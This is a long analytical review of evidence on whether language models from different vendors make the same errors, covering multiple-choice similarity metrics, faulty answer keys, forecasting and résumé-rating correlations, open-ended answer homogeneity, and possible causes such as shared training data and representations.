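CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

For example, take two pairs of models that always put all their probability on one of four options. The models in the first pair are each 60% accurate and pick the same option on 55% of the questions. Equally accurate independent models would do so on 41.3%, so CAPA is 0.23. The models in the second pair are each 90% accurate and pick the same option on 85% of the questions. Equally accurate independent models would do so on 81.3%, so CAPA is 0.20. The second pair agrees far more often but is slightly less similar once accuracy is corrected for.

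Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the reasoning tasks.

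A version of CAPA without probabilities showed the same trend, as did error consistency, which counts only whether both models are right or wrong. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the two models' full probability distributions and does not adjust for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

CAPA includes agreement on correct answers, so it can rise even if the models' wrong answers are no more alike. Suppose two weak models guess on every question in a ten-option test. Their CAPA is 0. Now suppose two better models both know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess on the rest. Each is 55% accurate, and they pick the same option on 55% of the questions, compared with the formula's expected 32.5%. Their CAPA is 0.33 because their errors fall on the same half of the questions, but when both are wrong, they pick the same option only one time in nine, as they would by chance.

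Some of the trend probably comes from this, because the 130 models include tiny ones such as Pythia 160M, which can do little more than guess on ten-option questions. Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their result. They grouped the questions by how many models got them right and found similar CAPA values in every group, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. This suggests that the models have more in common than finding the same questions hard. But the check averaged over models at all accuracy levels, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models are still more alike on equally hard questions.

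The 130 models also did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini, and they came from the same leaderboard as much of the data that Kim and colleagues used. The two studies therefore don't fully confirm each other. Helm is the more useful second source, because it covers closed models and because agreement is measured only on questions that both models got wrong. In the Helm data, this agreement clearly increases with the models' accuracy.

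One pair of models can have a higher both-wrong agreement rate than another and still produce fewer shared wrong answers. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of these. Comparing their answers would then miss shared errors on 8% of all questions. If two newer models are both wrong on only 5% of questions and match on 80% of these, the comparison would miss shared errors on 4%. However, it would also catch a smaller share of the questions that both models get wrong, 20% for the newer pair compared with 60% for the older pair.

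The multiple-choice format may itself produce some of this increase. A weak model that gets a question wrong may have chosen any of the wrong options, but a strong model can usually rule out the implausible ones, so its errors are likely to be the most plausible wrong answer. If two strong models both narrow ten options down to the correct answer and the same wrong one, they will give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Kim and colleagues note that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct, and they suggest developing a measure that accounts for this.

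### Wrong answer keys

Strong models' remaining errors may also be more alike because some come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that chooses the correct option is marked wrong for the same answer.

Bradley found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models failed. On one of these, all the models chose the same option, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

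He regards these cases as exceptional. Across the 160 questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly between about 23%, the value expected from random choice, and 100%.

A few wrong keys can greatly change the both-wrong agreement rate of strong models, because these models have few other errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of which have a wrong key. Two equally good models answer each question independently, and when they are actually wrong, they pick a wrong option at random. Without the wrong keys, their both-wrong agreement rate would be 33% at any accuracy.

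| True accuracy of each model | Accuracy according to the key | Questions on which both lose the mark | Both-wrong agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 172 | 35% |
| 85% | 83% | 40 | 55% |
| 97% | 95% | 20 | 93% |

In this example, the both-wrong agreement rate rises steeply with accuracy, even though the models never share a mistake more often than they would by chance. The middle row is most relevant to the data from Kim and colleagues, because the best models on Helm answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

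But wrong answer keys cannot explain the high average rates. Typical Hugging Face models in the study were wrong on about half the questions. By a rough calculation, well over a thousand of the 12,032 questions would need wrong keys to raise agreement when both models are wrong from 12.7% to 42.3%. It is much more plausible that they account for part of the increase among the strongest models.

The best test would be to correct the keys, remove ambiguous questions and measure the trend again, but neither study reports doing this. Goel and colleagues kept only the questions whose text and keyed answer were the same in every model's file, which removes inconsistencies but not wrong keys. Their groups of hard questions don't solve the problem either, because a question with a wrong key looks like one that almost no model can answer.

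### Newer models

Models released since those studies make so few errors on many tests that faulty questions can decide the result. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* gave 233 exam questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which made five, eight and nine errors. The study concludes that the models' error patterns diverge, but its significance tests suggest that they do not.

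The study used McNemar's test, which depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so the number of shared errors can be worked out from the published p-values. If the study used the exact form of the test, Claude and Gemini each failed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 failed, so all three models failed at least three of the same questions. If their failures were independent, GPT-5.1 and Claude would have shared only about 0.2 errors on average.

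This is strong evidence of coincident failure on this test, but it involves only a few questions. Three errors in the answer key could explain the questions that all three models failed. The published figures also don't show whether the models chose the same wrong options.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 leading models. All 15 were wrong on 6 of 200 difficult MMLU-Pro questions and on 16 of 480 questions in an easier mixture. They all failed together far more often than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, even with only one model per vendor. The questions that every model got wrong could be very hard or faulty.

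Tests in which models judge other models' answers also give some support to the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models had to pick the better of two responses. On one dataset, the errors of leading models from different vendors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open one was only 0.07. The difference was less clear on a second dataset. Wrong labels could contribute here too, and the paper does not identify the cause.

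By contrast, a small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answers as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models more often than expected, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models tested, did not. The expected rate came from a baseline that keeps the overall frequency of the answers fixed. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. Stronger models also make fewer errors, so a real excess would be harder to detect.

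### Why generated code gave the opposite result

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models share fewer failures in code. This does not directly contradict the multiple-choice results, because Nogueira and colleagues compared programs test by test within a single problem, whereas Kim and colleagues looked across thousands of questions. The programming study also left out the hardest problems, on which strong models would be most likely to fail together.

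On a multiple-choice question, a strong model may find only one wrong option plausible. A program isn't chosen from a list, so a strong model that misunderstands a programming problem can still get it wrong in its own way. Much of the work that buyers give to agents is closer to programming in this respect. An agent that adds up a year of carrier overcharges can arrive at any figure, so multiple-choice tests can't show how often two agents would report the same wrong total.

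## Shared errors in forecasts, ratings and open-ended answers

When the answer is a number, two models can make the same kind of mistake without giving the same answer. If the carriers overcharged the logistics firm by $41,200, reports of $38,500 and $37,900 are both too low, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers who study forecasts and ratings therefore measure whether one model's answers tend to be too high on the same questions as another's. Many requests for free text have no correct answer, so researchers instead measure how similar the models' answers are. Both kinds of measure are also affected by things other than the models' mistakes, which can account for much of the result.

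### Three models forecasting the same events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers had become known between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and gave one probability that the event would happen. Its error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a forecast of 0.7 has an error of −0.3 if the event happened.

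| Pair | Error correlation, all 568 questions | Error correlation, 414 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.781 |

The last column leaves out questions whose answers may have been in the models' training data, since many of the events took place before the models existed. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Removing these 154 questions hardly changed the correlations.

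The check wrongly keeps questions that only one or two of the models remembered, and wrongly removes questions that were just easy. The remaining questions therefore make the models look worse than they are. The models' Brier scores on these questions (the average squared error, so lower is better) were between 0.212 and 0.248, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%.

To see what a correlation of 0.771 means for someone who averages several forecasts, suppose that n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² and that every pair has the correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has the variance

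σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging m forecasts would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.771 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro puts the number at about 1.3, which is the formula's result for an unlimited number of such models, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would count as about 2.1.

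### How the outcome raises the correlation

All forecasters of an event share its outcome, and this alone can make their errors highly correlated. Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin flips. Both know that the chance of heads is 50%, but each adds a random slip with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, independently of the other. The slips contribute 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance of each person's errors. The coin contributes 0.25, and this part is identical for both people. The correlation between their errors is therefore

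0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

By the formula above, three such people count as 1.03 independent forecasters. That figure is correct for averaging, which can't improve their scores much because nearly all of their error comes from the coin. But their slips are completely independent. If they made no slips and always said 50%, the correlation would rise to 1, so a high correlation can also mean that the forecasters are good.

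The size of this effect in Spiro's data depends on how unpredictable the events were. A rough guide is the combined forecast of Metaculus users, whose Brier score of 0.084 was about half that of the models. If we treat the users' forecast as the best available probability, chance contributes about 0.084 to the variance of each model's errors, which averages about 0.16. Removing this shared part lowers the average correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5.

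That would still be substantial dependence, but the estimate is uncertain. It assumes that the models knew nothing about the outcomes that the users didn't, which would be false if answers had leaked to them. Some of the remaining correlation could also come from news that the users could follow while a question was open but the models lacked. Three models missing the same news will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

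The models' forecasts were also less alike than the phrase "single oracle" suggests. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The published figures imply that this difference was 25 to 29 percentage points for every pair of models (as a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight). Someone comparing two models' forecasts would often have seen them disagree.

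All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. GPT-4o overestimated by 12 percentage points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Over 568 questions, luck in the outcomes would typically shift these averages by only one or two points. The correlations don't reflect this bias, because a model's average error doesn't affect a correlation. Averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove the bias.

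### The comparison with people

Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and that the models' errors are therefore about three to five times as correlated. The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on the wisdom of crowds. Spiro doesn't say how they calculated it or whether their forecasters answered yes-or-no questions.

The same calculation on similar questions would be unlikely to give such low values. Suppose two people forecast each coin flip by choosing 0% or 100% at random. Their forecasts would be as erratic as possible, but their errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. Real events are usually more predictable than coin flips, so lower values are possible. But if chance contributes 0.084 to the variance, as in the estimate above, two people with independent slips would have a correlation of 0.3 only if they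 typically missed the best probability by about 44 percentage points.

The human range probably comes from a different calculation or a different kind of question, so it doesn't show that models' errors are more correlated than people's. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions.

### Whether the models' errors reach human forecasts

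Spiro also tested whether people had started to adopt the models' errors. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 179 of the questions were open both before and after that date. For each one, Spiro checked whether people's combined forecast had moved towards the models' forecast between the last one before November 2022 and the first one after January 2023.

People's forecasts tended to move towards the models' (a correlation of 0.20). But this could happen without the models influencing anyone, because people learn more as an event approaches and the models' forecasts also contain some truth. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, a forecast 10 points away from the models' moved only about 0.2 points closer, which was not statistically significant. The test would have detected a real effect of that size only 23% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the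 models had no influence.

In a third analysis, Spiro calculated the average error of the models and of Metaculus users in five subject areas, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two sets of average errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, both the models and the users overestimated by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes the earlier match as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data.

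Five subject areas are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the change was not statistically significant. The earlier match may also have arisen because the models and the users were scored on the same outcomes. The published table gives only one figure per subject for the models. If that figure covers both periods, about three-quarters of the questions behind it are from before ChatGPT, and chance outcomes on those questions would affect both groups' results. For example, there were only 16 earlier technology questions, and if unusually few of those events happened, both groups would appear too optimistic about technology.

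### Rating résumés

Ratings raise a similar problem, because researchers usually compare them with one person's judgement. Kim and colleagues, who also analysed the leaderboard answers, had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error.

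For two average models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. As in the multiple-choice data, better models had more correlated errors. For two models whose ratings were both one standard deviation closer to the human ratings than average, the predicted correlation was about 0.74.

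All 20 models' errors are measured against the same human ratings, just as all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose a person rates a résumé 4 when most recruiters would rate it 7. Every model that rates it 7 then has an error of +3, so the person's mistake looks like one the models share. Kim and colleagues note that these ratings are subjective.

Without subtracting the human ratings, the average correlation between two models' ratings was about 0.64. This is more than their agreement with the human ratings can explain. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. Two models with that level of agreement and nothing else in common would have a correlation of only 0.73², or 0.53, with each other. The models therefore share something that the human ratings don't capture. It could be a common bias, such as a preference for a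 certain style of résumé, or better judgement of the candidates than the human ratings reflect. Ratings by several recruiters would help to distinguish these explanations.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues then simulated many firms screening résumés with different models. Every firm advertises the same job, ranks all the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of the applicants get no interview anywhere.

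If every firm used the same model with the same instructions, they would all choose the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. Using different models prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but leaves much more than random ranking would.

Random choice is a poor baseline, though, because good recruiters should also agree on who is unsuitable. The 60 résumés came in equal numbers from three groups, roughly general IT, web development, and consulting and finance, so for any one job, 40 applicants came from a different group. Firms that judged every résumé perfectly would reject many of those 40. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if applicants are a poor fit, but the 20% figure does not separate poorly matched applicants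 from good candidates whom every model underrated.

Another simulation by Kim and colleagues is more useful for choosing a second model. In it, each firm could hire only one person, and the researchers judged the hires by their human ratings. Of the ways to assign models to firms, using the latest model from each AI company was best at getting the highest-rated applicants hired. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy mattered more in this case.

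### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Studies of free text have mostly used requests that have many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is close to 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if their lists point in the same direction.

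Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different vendors, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection and got similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, which they say only illustrate the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 open models that Jiang and colleagues had also tested. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity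 of 0.70 to 0.72 across up to 50 requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a language, and tend to be similar in length and tone.

Two models could therefore have an average similarity of 0.71 even if they never produced the same idea. Some of the effect remains, however, because between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the ideas directly and found that 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models involved a river.

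People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so one would need human answers to know whether the models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. They measured the distance between answers as 1 minus their similarity.

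| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as the people's, but the models resembled each other much more than the people did. Part of this gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the first test, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.708 and 0.850. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible also narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

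Changing the vendor made little difference. On an extended version of the first test, the average distance was 0.445 between models from different vendors and 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models. The gap was not statistically significant, and Llama was the only family tested this way.

Studies disagree on whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended requests have grown more similar since 2023. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures of content and form, and found that among models from 2024 to 2026, each model's answers became more consistent, but different models did not become more alike. It also found that current models tend to say similar things in different words, and that comparing whole answers only partly captures how similar their content is. The choice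 of measure may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

### Why similar wording is not shared error

Two models that both compare time to a river have not made a mistake, since the request has no wrong answer. So the similarity scores in these studies don't measure how often models are wrong together.

The scores can also mislead when there is a right answer. Suppose two agents send the logistics firm almost identical reports, except that one gives the overcharge as $41,200 and the other as $38,500. The reports would score as very similar, but the firm would see straight away that one must be wrong. Two other reports might differ in structure, tone and length but both leave out the fuel surcharges. They would score as less similar even though they contain the same error.

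In Tieman and Markou's data, too, the similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended answers only weakly predicted how often the models shared wrong answers.

When a buyer asks two vendors' models to review a report, both could still miss the same problem if they tend to raise the same few ideas. A reviewing model has to generate its own list of possible problems, which is more like listing uses for a hammer than answering a multiple-choice question. To test whether models share these errors, researchers would have to plant known errors in reports and count how many both models miss.

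## What makes models from different vendors fail together

Spiro suggests three reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made such similar forecasting errors. All three vendors train on large parts of the public internet, use human ratings to make their models more helpful, and build on the same kind of neural network, the transformer. These are reasonable guesses, but Spiro did not test them.

To test one possible cause, a researcher would change one thing, such as the training data, keep everything else the same and see whether the errors change. This is usually too expensive with large models, so most studies compare models that already exist. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that such comparisons are open to confounding and rest on strong assumptions that researchers can't test. For example, two models from one company usually have similar training data, architecture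 and post-training. If their errors are unusually alike, any of these could be the reason.

### Hard and ambiguous tasks

Some tasks would make two models fail together even if their developers had nothing in common. Suppose the logistics firm asks two agents for its total overcharges without saying whether to include tax. If both exclude tax when the firm wanted it included, the firm's unclear instruction caused both errors. An input can also be hard for everyone, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained coincident failures among programs from separate teams. Knight and Leveson's students overlooked tracks that double back, and they did so years before anyone could have learned that mistake from the web.

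Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions can link errors. When a single model answered each question independently, Ali detected no pattern in which questions it got right or wrong together. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt or the same random seed. A buyer who sends the same prompt to two vendors' models might link their errors in a similar way, though Ali didn't test this.

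The evidence on hard inputs comes mostly from older kinds of machine learning. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that different systems tended to succeed or fail on the same cases in every dataset it examined. One possible reason is that some cases are hard. The study looked at whether the systems' shared results on photographs of skin lesions were related to how accurately dermatologists judged the same photographs. It also calculated how often the systems would fail together if cases varied in difficulty, and the result matched the observed pattern better than a baseline that ignored difficulty.

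*Trivial or impossible* (2021) comes closer to an experiment. It trained 30 image-recognition networks on each of three datasets, varying their architecture, the order of the training data and many other settings. Some networks trained on samples with no images in common. The study concludes that many images are either trivial or impossible for the networks, which masks the differences between the networks. If so, two networks could share many errors without sharing any training images, although the separate samples in this study came from the same collection.

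Shared errors are weak evidence of shared training data. If models from five vendors all give the same wrong answer about a rare tax rule, they may all have learned it from the same mistaken web page, or the rule may be so complicated that any model would misapply it. Similarly, a model could have picked up the circle mistake in the missile programs from published code or made it independently.

The two explanations also overlap, since a question may be hard for models because the web rarely discusses it. How hard people found the questions on the Polish medical exams explained little of the models' shared errors, so the models must share something else, such as their data, design or training methods.

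### Shared training data

Many websites repeat the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Two companies that collect web pages separately will both pick up this claim, and their models may both learn to repeat it. The same could happen with faulty code that programmers have copied into many public repositories.

It is hard to tell how much the vendors' training data overlaps. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) predicted that companies would use increasingly standardised collections of training data, but it also noted that many companies train their own models on more private data than public data. It called for research on whether similar data leads to the same failures. Nearly five years later, Spiro could still only presume that the three vendors' data partly differed.

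*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested architecture separately from data. For each of six random seeds, the researchers trained a small transformer, a small modern recurrent network and a small state-space model on the same web text in the same order. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the log probabilities that the models gave to words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between different architectures.

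Three simple features explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. If models rely on features like these, they could all learn the same common false phrase.

Michaelov and colleagues also compared models trained on two different collections of text, and found that they went through the same stages of learning. Large collections of English probably have similar statistics, so two vendors might share errors even if their training data had no documents in common. But the 18 models the researchers trained themselves had fewer than 170 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. A high correlation also reflects the words that the models predict well, so it does not show that they would give the same wrong answers.

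A comparison of existing models gives a similar result. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how far 67 models agreed on which words of a document get the most attention, that is, which words most influence how a model processes the others. For comparison, agreement was only 0.014 when two models read different documents.

| Pair of models | Number of pairs | Agreement |
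|---|---|---|
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same design, different random seed | 225 | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 28 | 0.788 |
| Different developer and data | 85 | 0.755 |

Models from different developers, trained on different data, agree only slightly less than models that differ just in their random seed. This isn't a controlled experiment, since each row contains different models. Attention is also only indirectly related to wrong answers.

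The evidence linking shared training data to actual mistakes is correlational. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four vendors on their knowledge of writing systems and found that they over- and underestimated the same features. It attributes this to web text because the four models differ in essentially every other respect. This overstates the differences, since vendors also use similar architectures and post-training. A mistake in the study's reference data would also make all four models look wrong in the same direction.

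### Shared architecture

Models with the same design may also have the same limits. For example, most language models read text in chunks of several characters, which makes it harder for them to count the letters in a word.

The evidence suggests that architecture is a minor cause. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, sharing an architecture had a small effect. Some of that effect probably comes from shared training, since many models on the leaderboard they studied are variants of the same original.

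*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compared how transformers and two other classes of network represent features of language. Models tended to resemble others from the same family and period, but their class of architecture did not predict the resemblance. Together with the experiment by Michaelov and colleagues, this suggests that a buyer would gain little from choosing a second model just because it has an unusual architecture.

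### Convergent internal representations

Good models may also become alike internally, whatever their data or design. A model represents each input as a list of numbers and, as with embedding models, similar inputs get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

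To compare two models, Huh and colleagues take each item in a collection and find the k items that each model places nearest to it. They then calculate the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. If k is 10 and the models share four neighbours, the score for that item is 0.4.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that language models that predicted text better had representations more like those of image models, based on a comparison of Wikipedia captions and their matching pictures. They offer several reasons for this. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, whereas two small models may each end up with a different imperfect one.

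Convergence of this kind would make models share errors only if their common picture of the world was wrong in places, for instance if every model confused two diseases because doctors describe them in similar words. Two models that converged on a perfectly accurate picture would agree because both were right. Kim and colleagues mention similar representations as a possible mechanism behind the correlated errors they found, but they did not test it.

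Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found more direct evidence of a common structure. Two embedding models usually turn the same text into incompatible lists of numbers, like two maps of the same city with different grids. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between such models without using data on which lists came from the same text. For passages similar to the training data, 82% to 100% of translated lists, depending on the pair of models, were closer to the second model's list for the same text than to its lists for any of 8,191 other texts. For medical records, the figure was as low as 1% for one pair.

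Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the convergence is weaker than it looked. They showed that some measures give larger models higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger models' representations are longer lists of numbers. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher by chance alone.

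To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly changed which items they paired and used the recalculated scores as a baseline. After this correction, measures that compare the whole layout of the representations showed little convergence, but models still agreed on which items were close to each other.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement depends on the size of the collection. Two models are less likely to pick the same nearest neighbours from a larger collection, and agreement collapsed unless the researchers increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion. They conclude that image and text models share only a coarse structure. For instance, two models might both place dogs near wolves but disagree about which dogs are most alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the nearest-neighbour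 evidence shows much weaker agreement than the original claim requires.

These replies weaken the case that convergence causes shared errors, because good models probably make many of their mistakes on fine distinctions. But much of the debate concerns image models and text models, which are likely to be less alike than two language models trained on similar text.

### Post-training and other models' answers

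Vendors could also make their models alike during post-training, for example by hiring raters with similar preferences or buying example answers from the same supplier. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed four open models through three stages of post-training to see how it affects the variety of a model's answers to open-ended requests. After the first stage, which used example answers, a model's repeated answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly.

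Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the example answers had caused this. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only gone through pretraining on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test. For four of the five topics, the model still clearly preferred one image, so it had probably learned these preferences during pretraining.

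Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model never used that comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They had to repeat an implausible example five to seven times before the model learned it.

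They conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining. If so, two vendors can't expect to get rid of shared habits just by using different example answers. But this experiment used a small model, a small set of examples and harmless metaphors. Repetition did teach the model a new answer, so two vendors that bought the same examples could also teach their models the same mistake. In a preliminary analysis, phrase frequency in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which metaphors the model preferred, so the habits don't simply reflect what is most common on the web.

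A developer can also train its model on answers from another company's model. Fortier and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained Llama on metaphors written by Anthropic's Claude. Goel and colleagues note that human annotation is slow and expensive, which makes it attractive to have models label training data.

Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had been less similar. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because the weaker model had knowledge that the stronger one lacked. If a model can pick up knowledge from another model's labels, it can presumably pick up mistakes too. Buyers rarely know whose answers a vendor has used for training, so it is hard to tell how much this contributes to shared errors between vendors' models.

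### Undisclosed shared models

Two agents may also fail together because they run on the same model. If two agent vendors both call Claude, for instance, their agents will have much the same weaknesses even if the vendors give Claude different instructions and tools.

According to Ghumare, Agent2Agent does not require a vendor to disclose its model. A vendor could presumably name the model in the agent's card, but it could later switch models without the client noticing. A buyer who wants two different models therefore has to ask both vendors, and ideally put their answers in the contracts.

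Models with different brand names can also make nearly identical errors, as the pair from Google and Writer did. In Ali's study of 24 models, only a marginal pattern remained in the errors after he corrected for guessing and for the models' bias toward certain answer letters. He traced that pattern partly to two pairs of nearly identical models.

Vendors may also start from the same base model and train it further in different ways. Three of the embedding models that Jha and colleagues studied were built on BERT, an older language model. The lists of numbers these three produced were so similar that the researchers could match texts between them at least 99% of the time without translating one model's lists into another's. This almost never worked between models with different starting points.

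Further training can reduce how much two systems' failures overlap, but the effect is hard to predict. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compared several ways of adapting one base model to different tasks. Failures overlapped most when the base model stayed fixed, but changing only 0.08% of its parameters reduced the overlap about as much as allowing all of them to change. A buyer therefore can't use how much of the base model two products share to judge how independent their failures are.

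### Predicting shared failures from the models' writing

Buyers who can't find out how two models were developed can still compare what they write. Tieman and Markou tested whether this helps to predict shared wrong answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and compared the answers with a compression program, which shrinks a text by exploiting patterns in it. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of texts x and y joined together, the distance between them is

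distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, suppose two texts have compressed lengths of 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If they share no patterns, the joined text compresses to 2,200 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share many patterns and the joined text compresses to 1,600 bytes, the distance is 0.5.

Part of this distance depends only on which characters the models use, such as when one model uses more punctuation than another. To separate this part from the rest, Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer at random, measured the distances between the shuffled answers, and isolated the part of the original distance that these could not predict. They then compared each part with their measure of shared wrong answers, which corrects for the models' error rates and for tempting wrong options.

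| Distance between the models' answers | Correlation with shared wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original distance | +0.101 |
| Distance after shuffling | +0.150 |
| Remaining distance, due to the order of the text | −0.148 |

These are average rank correlations across ten sets of test questions, after controlling for the models' accuracy. Only the last has the expected sign, with models that arrange their text more differently sharing fewer wrong answers. The result therefore depends heavily on the correction for characters, and a buyer who compared compressed files without it would be misled.

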